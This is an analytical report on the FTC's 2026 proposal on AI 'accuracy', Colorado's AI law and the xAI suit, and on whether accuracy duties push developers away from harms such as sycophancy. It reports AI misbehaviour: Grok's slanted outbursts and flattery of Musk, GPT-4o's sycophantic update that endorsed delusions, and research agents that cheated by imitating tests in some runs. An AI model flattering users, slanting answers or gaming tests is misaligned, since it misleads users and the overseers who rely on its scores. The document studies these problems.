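The US federal government has invoked accuracy against developers who adjust their models for political or social reasons. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, proposed to treat some undisclosed adjustments as deception. Under the proposal, a developer that reduced bias in a hiring tool could face an investigation for making the tool less accurate. This gives developers a reason to avoid such work, but it is not yet clear whether any have.

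### Two executive orders and a proposal

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. According to *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, agencies may not buy models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) point out that the order lists specific ideas as objectionable, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. But the order also says the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" sold privately. Vendors can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing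 their system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, directed the FTC to explain how federal law on deception overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". It cited Colorado's AI law as an example. The FTC missed the order's 90-day deadline by more than three months.

The FTC (2026) announced its proposal on 1 July, after its commissioners voted 2–0 to seek public comments, and accepted comments until the end of the month. At the end of August, the official record of the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still listed it as a proposal with no effective date. There is no sign that the FTC has issued a final version since.

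### Colorado's law and the lawsuit

Colorado passed its original law, SB 24-205, in 2024. It prohibited "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, and was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. The law covered disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages one group even if nobody intended it to. It exempted systems designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

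Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general in April 2026 to halt the state's AI Act. xAI (2026) argued that Colorado was trying to embed its "preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", in breach of the constitutional right to free speech. The company also told the court that the law would force it to abandon its "disinterested pursuit of truth", according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*. However, the slant in Grok's explanations of posts about abortion came partly from X's own instructions.

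The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later with a different argument. It claimed that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination in favour of diversity. In the department's view, a developer could equalise outcomes between groups only by treating people differently by race or sex. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* calls the department's entry into the case the Trump administration's first move in court to limit states' power to regulate AI.

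No court had ruled on either argument when Colorado changed the law. In late April a judge paused enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, who expected the legislature to act. In May the legislature replaced the law with SB 26-189, which applies from January 2027. According to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, the new law requires developers to document their systems and companies that use them for important decisions to notify the people affected. If a decision breaks existing discrimination law, the developer can share liability, but only for certain uses, such as those it intended or advertised.

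According to HR Dive (2026), the pause gave xAI 28 days after a new law passed to file an amended complaint or ask the court to block enforcement. Gibson's (2026) summary of *xAI v. Weiser* still listed the suit as ongoing on 1 June, before that period ended.

### How the FTC reasons

The FTC argues that AI companies have told customers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems try to achieve what users ask for or would expect. Users therefore reasonably expect the systems to aim for truthful and accurate answers, and a company misleads them if it trains its system to pursue another goal without telling them. Such a company may be breaking federal law, because Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deception that is likely to affect a reasonable consumer's decisions. The FTC's example is a developer who trains a model to "correct what the developer believes are 'historical injustices'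 in the facts".

By the same argument, a company could not obey both Section 5 and a state law that required it to steer its system in this way without telling users. Federal law prevails in such a conflict, and obeying the state law would be no defence. The FTC thinks Colorado's revised law still raises this problem, because a developer that could be liable for a customer's discriminatory decisions might alter its model's outputs to protect itself.

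On this view, ordinary hallucinations are not deceptive, although a company could deceive people by understating how often they happen. For example, ChatGPT's false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen would not in itself be a violation if it resulted from the technology's limits. Because the American proposal targets a developer's undisclosed purpose, it does little to push developers to reduce factual errors.

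A company can avoid liability by telling users what its system is designed to do. The notice must be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, and it must be more prominent and persistent the further the system departs from those expectations. A sentence in the terms of service, or a single notice that later advertising contradicts, may not be enough. Arnold & Porter note that it is unclear whether a company could avoid liability simply by stating that it designs its outputs to comply with discrimination law.

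### What is a hiring tool's accuracy measured against?

Suppose a company wants a tool to screen applicants for a sales job. The developer trains it on the records of 100 men and 100 women who used to work there, along with their managers' ratings, which classed 60 of the men and 40 of the women as good. If the tool reproduced those ratings perfectly, it would pass 60 men and 40 women.

The developer then notices that the tool marks people down for gaps in their work history, which are more common among the women. Since 1991, federal law has barred employers from setting different pass marks for men and women, so the developer removes the penalty for gaps instead. The adjusted tool passes the same 100 people and another 20 women.

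Twenty of the adjusted tool's 200 decisions contradict the managers' ratings, so measured against those ratings, its accuracy has fallen from 100% to 90%. But if the company's sales records show that 60 of the women sold well, and that the managers had underrated 20 of them, then the original tool was only 90% accurate when judged by sales. Whether the adjusted tool does better depends on which 20 women it adds.

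| | Accuracy judged by managers' ratings | Accuracy judged by sales |
|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 100% | 90% |
| Adjusted tool, if all 20 added women sold well | 90% | 100% |
| Adjusted tool, if only 7 of them sold well | 90% | 87% |

The adjustment makes the tool better at predicting sales only if more than half of the added women sold well. Equal pass rates for men and women do not show that the adjustment has succeeded, even though the managers' ratings were unfair. Sales figures may also be a poor standard, for instance if managers gave men the richest territories.

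If the managers had rated everyone fairly, the adjustment would have made the tool worse. If an employer had asked for the best predictor of sales and the developer had made the change without telling them, the employer would have good reason to feel misled.

The FTC's proposal is compatible with either standard. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a commentary from a privacy professionals' association, notes that accuracy could mean faithfully reflecting the training data, even if they are skewed, or using data that reflect reality. The FTC's main test is what the user wants, and an employer presumably wants people who sell well, whatever past managers thought of them. On that reading, removing an unfair penalty serves the user without distorting anything. But a cautious developer could not rely on that reading, because the FTC's example of deception is a developer correcting what it believes to be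 injustices.

The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* objects that the FTC wrongly assumes that any attempt to reduce bias makes a system less accurate. The example supports that objection, and so do the simulated survey respondents whose answers exaggerated political differences. But some adjustments do reduce accuracy, so a developer has to test each one against a standard it can defend.

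### The case for the proposal

People increasingly use AI systems for financial, legal and medical guidance. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that this makes the systems' integrity a matter of consumer protection. The experiments with slanted writing assistants support the concern, and a rule covering only false statements would have missed the slant.

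Some real cases also seem to fit. In 2025 Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and it later gave Musk unrealistic praise. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF want the FTC to withdraw its proposal, but they describe these incidents as exactly the kind of harm the FTC says the proposal would address. They also accept that ordinary deception law may apply when a company says its product does one thing and secretly designs it to do another.

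Supporters can add that the proposal would not ban any design. A developer could sell a model with any political outlook, or a hiring tool that gave up some accuracy to select more women, as long as users knew and no other law forbade it. This is less intrusive than a duty to tell the truth, because the FTC would have to compare what a company promised with what it built rather than settle every disputed question.

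However, disclosure might satisfy the law without protecting anyone's judgement. Warnings did not protect users of the writing assistants, but an employer can at least respond to a notice by asking for the tool's test results or choosing another tool.

### Free speech

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that a developer exercises editorial judgement when it chooses training data, decides which answers to reward and writes the model's instructions. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that social media companies express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts, and the groups think the same protection covers how a developer designs a model. They ask readers to imagine an agency telling newspapers that subscribers expect the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its practices or carry a prominent disclaimer.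 They think the FTC takes sides, because it names "equity" and the correction of "historical injustices" as its examples of distortion. A later government could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to reply that the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial statements. This reply is strong when a company has made a specific promise. The FTC has acted against companies that exaggerated the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text or claimed that a chatbot could replace a lawyer. The reply is weaker when the FTC has to infer the promise. Sayyed (2026) objects that the FTC infers a single promise for the whole industry even though companies market their products differently. For example, xAI has advertised Grok as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic has advertised Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". The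 advocacy groups add that the FTC cites no survey or complaints to show what users expect.

The disclosure route raises its own free speech problem. US law lets the government require companies to publish uncontroversial facts about their products, but makes it much harder to require them to declare a belief. A developer who thinks that removing the penalty for career gaps made its tool more accurate would have to tell customers that it had put another goal ahead of accuracy. The groups suggest that the government could instead require developers to publish their system prompts, which already exist and would not require developers to declare a belief. But a system prompt would not reveal a slant that came from training.

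### Legal authority and vagueness

A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law but does not create new law. The advocacy groups compare the proposal with the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to enforce principles from a policy statement against the internet provider Comcast. An appeals court threw out the commission's order in 2010. The FTC could still sue a company under Section 5 and ask a court to accept its theory, but it cannot override Colorado's law by publishing a statement.

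The option of disclosure also weakens the claim that state and federal law conflict. If a prominent notice is enough to prevent deception, a developer could adjust its hiring tool to comply with Colorado's law and tell its customers so. The two laws would then conflict directly only if the state forbade that disclosure, and the groups say that the FTC has identified no state law that requires deception. The FTC could answer, as Arnold & Porter suggest, that a state law can also be invalid because it obstructs the purpose of a federal one. On this argument, fear of liability pushes developers to make changes that are difficult to disclose fully.

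The vagueness objection is most relevant to work on bias, because developers must decide what to build before any court rules. The FTC concedes in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that terms such as "the best possible output" would lead to subjective decisions. The advocacy groups note that accuracy is easy to define for a medical tool with known answers, harder to define for a tool that judges job applications, and incoherent for the behaviour of a language model as a whole. They also expect uneven enforcement, since the government never acted against xAI over Grok's outbursts but has repeatedly clashed with Anthropic, which Trump has called "woke".

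### Have developers changed their work on bias?

The proposal could affect developers even if courts eventually rejected it, because an FTC investigation is expensive. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF predict "a chilling effect" on product design. In Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), Noah Kenney, a consultant on AI governance, said the proposal's real effect was "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption". These are forecasts, and the groups offered no data on changes in developers' behaviour. The comment period closed only 30 days after the announcement, too soon to measure any effect.

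Developers also have reasons to continue working against bias. Federal and state discrimination laws still apply to employers, who will want tools that don't expose them to lawsuits. Colorado's new duties begin in January 2027, and the European requirements for hiring systems follow in December.

To learn whether the proposal has discouraged work on bias, researchers would need to compare what developers tested and changed before and after July 2026. They would also have to separate its effect from that of the 2025 order, which had already given companies seeking federal contracts a reason to avoid anything that looked ideological. Published test results would be incomplete evidence, because a developer might keep testing for bias but stop reporting it, or continue the work under another name. For example, the developer of the hiring tool could describe removing the penalty for career gaps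 either as a correction for bias or as a better way to predict sales.

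## Do accuracy duties lead developers to neglect other harms?

The most common tests of language models focus on knowledge, and few would detect flattery or a user's loss of skill. Some legal scholars suspect that accuracy duties encourage this imbalance. No study has shown that they do, and most of the evidence points to other causes, such as how easy a harm is to score and how much it embarrasses the company.

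### The accuracy paradox and the steering claim

Li and colleagues use the term "accuracy paradox" for several related worries. People may check a model's answers less as it becomes more accurate, although this would cancel the benefit only if they had checked very thoroughly before. Regulators who see a good accuracy score may overlook answers that are true but slanted. A company that fears liability may train its model to give safe, mainstream answers, which would narrow the range of views its users encounter.

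Their most specific claim about the law is that the GDPR's idea of accuracy "may steer LLM developers to focus on addressing only factuality hallucinations", which roughly means factual errors. Li and colleagues are more definite in a version of the paper that compares European and American law, where they describe the main EU laws as "incentivizing optimization of surface-level correctness".

Li and colleagues base their argument on interpretations of legal texts and experiments on users, but they present no data on how developers choose tests or spend money. The law would lead developers to neglect other harms only if its accuracy duty covered the answers in question, the duty influenced what developers measure, those measurements affected where developers put their effort, and other harms received less attention as a result. If each of these four steps were 70% likely given the ones before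 it, the whole claim would be only about 24% likely.

Li and colleagues also suggest that developers respond to pressure for accuracy by making answers more fluent and confident, because this is the easiest way to look reliable. That could happen when raters judge answers by the impression they make, as in preference training. It is much less likely when a test compares answers with a key, since a confident wrong answer still scores zero.

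### Which answers do the duties cover?

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act gives the developer of an ordinary chatbot a direct reason to fix a wrong answer about rent caps. Li and colleagues themselves complain that in most real uses of language models accuracy is "neither required nor meaningfully regulated". This may be a fair criticism of the Act, but it weakens the claim that accuracy duties steer developers away from other harms, because a duty has little effect on how developers work on answers it does not cover.

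Developers may respond to what regulators emphasise as well as to what the law requires. Li and colleagues cite guidance from British, Belgian, Swedish and EU data protection bodies in which accuracy is central. But the Belgian body also tells organisations to use unbiased data in high-risk systems to prevent discrimination, so a developer who followed its guidance closely would work on bias too.

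The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models emphasises risks other than inaccuracy. The four main risks it names are harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. Li and colleagues criticise the list for omitting hallucination.

### What the common tests measure

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared widely used benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies that developers should consider under the code. From the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, they selected five benchmarks that these companies used, and they added a newer one. A language model then sorted all 194,955 questions into 22 categories, and its choices largely agreed with those of human experts on a sample of 597.

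| Category | Number of questions | Average share across the six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 | 0.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one question can belong to several categories. They show an imbalance, but the figure for hallucination overstates how much attention it receives. More than four fifths of the questions counted under hallucination come from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions on 57 subjects. A model that picks the wrong answer in a law exam may lack the knowledge. TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, supplied less than 1% of them.

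The results also depend on how the researchers grouped the categories. Questions about manipulation make up less than 1% of the average benchmark. But when Prandi and colleagues calculated coverage of the code's four main risks, they counted hallucination and bias as parts of harmful manipulation, which raised its coverage to 88%. None of the 22 categories is specifically about sycophancy, over-trust, loss of skill or homogenisation, so a developer could cover the whole list and still miss these harms.

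The dates of the benchmarks are evidence that the law did not cause the imbalance. Five of the six date from before 2023, and the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. The GDPR is older, but a developer worried about a complaint under it would want to test claims about private individuals, which exam questions rarely cover. The companies' documents also showed no special concern with falsehood. All five companies used MMLU, but only two used TruthfulQA, and two used BBQ, the main test of bias.

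European rules can also encourage people to measure other harms. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a system for testing models against the code's four main risks. The researchers matched public benchmarks to specific harms, and those harms to the legal categories. They collected 1,188 questions from 19 benchmarks and limited how many came from each, so that no single test would dominate as MMLU does in the earlier count. Because the researchers chose the benchmarks, their work shows that usable tests exist for these risks, but not that developers rely on them.

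### Tests that reward guessing

The usual tests are not well designed even to reduce factual error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know" and the tenth gave at most partial credit. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets four of them right and scores 64, but gives 36 false answers. A developer who chose the higher-scoring model would choose the one that misinforms people more.

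Kalai and colleagues propose that tests include a stated confidence threshold, t, above which a model should answer. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, so the cautious model in the example would still score 60, but the guesser would fall to 28.

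The researchers want the most influential benchmarks to adopt this rule. They argue that a separate hallucination test would do little while so many other tests reward guessing. Some tests now score a model's knowledge separately from its willingness to admit ignorance. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the part of the AA-Omniscience benchmark that measures factual recall, but 15th on the part that measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined.

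Kalai and colleagues also help to explain mistakes like the wrong birth date in noyb's complaint about ChatGPT. When facts follow no pattern, a model cannot infer the ones that rarely appear in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, their analysis predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. If the GDPR's right to correction strongly influenced testing, one would expect popular tests to give credit for answering "I don't know" when a model is unsure of someone's birthday. Most reward guessing instead, although companies may use different tests internally.

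The best-supported version of the accuracy paradox is that pursuing a higher accuracy score can increase the number of false answers. But the cause is a scoring rule borrowed from exams, and developers could change that rule without giving up on accuracy.

### What developers publish

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result, and 3 enough detail to interpret the result. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, while evaluations by outsiders averaged 2.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers because the researchers included only peer-reviewed papers from their literature search, and a paper about bias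 naturally explains how it measured bias.

Developers' reporting on bias generally became less detailed over time. In one of the study's ten interviews, someone from a company said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same person said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews are too few to represent the industry, but they suggest regulation is one of several influences.

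The decline was also uneven. The average bias score was 1.5 in the first quarter of 2023, 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 in the third. These averages depend on which companies released models in each quarter. Reuel and colleagues did not score tests of factual accuracy, so their study cannot show whether work on accuracy replaced work on bias.

The next table gives examples from the three companies' system cards (the reports they publish on a model's tests), launch announcements and related safety research. "Measured" means the company reported a test result, and "mentioned" means it referred to the harm without much detail. The table is not complete, so "none identified" does not mean a company has never published a result.

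| Harm | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Measured (Claude Sonnet 5) | Measured (GPT-5) | Measured (Gemini 2.5) |
| Stereotypes and bias | Measured (Claude Opus 4.6) | Measured (some models up to 2025) | Measured (some models up to 2025) |
| Sycophancy | Measured (Claude Sonnet 5) | Measured (GPT-5) | Mentioned (Gemini 3) |
| Encouraging delusions | Mentioned (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Measured (GPT-5) | None identified |
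| Shifting opinions | Measured as political even-handedness (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Measured as political slant (GPT-5) | Measured as manipulation (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Loss of skill, over-trust, homogenisation | None identified | None identified | None identified |

The harms in the last row are hard to find by grading one answer at a time, because changes in skill and trust occur in the user, and homogenisation appears only across many answers. The developers test for several harms other than factual error, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the law has led them to address falsehood alone.

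What developers publish about a harm is a poor guide to how much they work on it. A company may test for a harm and keep the result private, or publish a score on an easy test and do little else. It may also study a harm outside its model documentation, as Google did when it measured what students in Sierra Leone learned with Gemini. Some models do well on BBQ but still write stereotyped stories, so a high score does not show that the test covers the problem.

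### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in 2025 offers a rare view of how a company decides what to test. The company finished releasing the update, a new version of GPT-4o, on 25 April. Many users soon complained about its flattery, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the model even endorsed delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

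OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of why an update made its model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

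A signal that looks useful in isolation can change which answer scores higher overall if its weight increases modestly. In an invented example, the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer two points ahead. If ratings have 20% of the weight and the main signal has the rest, the frank answer leads by 0.4 points (0.8 − 0.4). If ratings have 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points (0.8 − 0.6).

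OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. OpenAI had researched related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had no test for sycophancy in its release process.

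OpenAI said it used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress, not to block a release. The tests that could block a release dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users. The company therefore treated both factual error and sycophancy as less urgent than misuse, which suggests that a focus on accuracy did not crowd out sycophancy. The review attributes neither decision to the law.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch, even when users liked the model. In August 2025, it published results from a sycophancy test with GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports improvements on difficult conversations about self-harm and on emotional reliance among users under 18. These results show that OpenAI now measures more of the relevant behaviour, but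 not whether it would hold back a popular model because of a bad score.

### Other pressures on developers

Much of the emphasis on facts comes from how easy they are to score. A computer can easily check a date against an answer key, but someone has to decide how much praise for a business plan is too much. One of Reuel and colleagues' interviewees said that bias was "very contextual" and that no evaluations existed for it. That is an overstatement, since the BBQ benchmark tests for bias, but harms that depend on context would be harder to score than factual errors even if no country had an accuracy law.

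Customers also influence which harms developers address. A business that finds an invented figure in a report will probably complain, and may switch to another model. Sycophancy is less likely to provoke complaints because many people enjoy it, as OpenAI's early trial suggested. The backlash against GPT-4o shows that users object when flattery becomes obvious. If they gradually lose a skill without noticing, they are unlikely to complain.

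Lawsuits and newer laws also push developers to work on harms other than factual error. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. That December, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts, and allows injured users to sue.

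None of these depends on showing that a chatbot's statements were false. A reply telling a despairing teenager that their feelings make perfect sense might contain no factual error. Such pressure may help explain why OpenAI now reports on self-harm and emotional reliance in young people. But the Raine family's lawsuit cannot have prompted the company's promise of broader tests of its models' behaviour, which it made in May 2025, before the family sued.

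The threat of lawsuits and bad press seems to explain the gaps in developers' published tests better than accuracy duties do. A grieving family can sue, and a journalist can quote a flattering reply, but a developer risks little by ignoring homogenisation.

### Can developers reduce other harms once they measure them?

Developers may make faster progress on a harm once they have good tests for it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten problems to reduce in small language models, including hallucination, sycophancy, social bias and concealed uncertainty. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and used the score to plan the next attempt.

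For each problem, the agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one the training closed. A rise from 60% to 80% closes half the gap. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the appropriate root. If a method closed 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 25% on another, its overall score would be 40% (the square root of 0.64 × 0.25). If it made no progress on one of them, the overall score would be zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving only the score on the easiest benchmark.

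The leading methods also improved results for all ten problems on a test the agents had never seen. They remained effective on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly reduced the unwanted behaviour in simulated conversations. Improvements from training against only one benchmark did not carry over. This supports the concern that relying on a single measure, of accuracy or anything else, can lead developers to improve the score without fixing the problem.

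The agents' methods beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems for which people submitted ideas. The comparison was uneven because the human researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which favours lucky results. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of runs in which they detected cheating, such as building training data to imitate a test.

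The experiment is also evidence against a necessary trade-off between accuracy and other goals. In further runs on two larger models, agents worked on all ten problems at once and reduced them together. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 improved markedly over Sonnet 4.6 on both hallucination and sycophancy. However, Sonnet 5 was slightly more likely to give overly discouraging, dismissive or moralising replies, which a test for flattery alone would miss.

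Chen and colleagues defined sycophancy as deferring to a user's stated belief over the truth. This form is the closest to factual error and the easiest to score, but it excludes praising a risky plan to open a café or supporting one side of a quarrel. Their results therefore show that developers can reduce failures that already have good tests, but not that anyone could reduce lost skill or over-trust in the same way, because testing for those requires measuring people's skill and trust.

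### How to detect an effect of the law

To test the steering claim directly, researchers would need to compare how developers' work changes after an accuracy duty takes effect with how it changes among similar developers the duty does not cover. For example, developers of hiring tools might increase their work on accuracy from 40 to 60 hours a week after the AI Act's requirements take effect, while developers of comparable tools outside the rules increase theirs from 40 to 50. The law could account for the extra ten hours. That increase would not support the claim by itself, since a company can hire more people to work on accuracy without cutting its work on other harms. But if work on bias also fell from 20 to 15 hours in the first group and only from 20 to 18 in the second, the law might have displaced three hours of it.

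The AI Act's requirements will reach hiring tools eight months before they reach AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which offers a possible comparison. But developers will prepare in advance, and hiring tools differ from medical devices in many other ways. The Act also introduces its accuracy requirement together with duties to look for bias and provide human oversight. A change in developers' work would therefore show the combined effect of these duties, and work on bias might well increase.

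A decision on noyb's complaints in Ireland would allow a more specific test of the GDPR's effects. If the regulator ordered OpenAI to correct false statements about people, researchers could see whether the company's work on sycophancy or bias then slowed relative to its rivals' work. They would need internal records of budgets, staff time and abandoned tests, which regulators may be able to demand but outside researchers rarely see. They would also need independent tests of the models, because a company could spend less on a harm and still reduce it.
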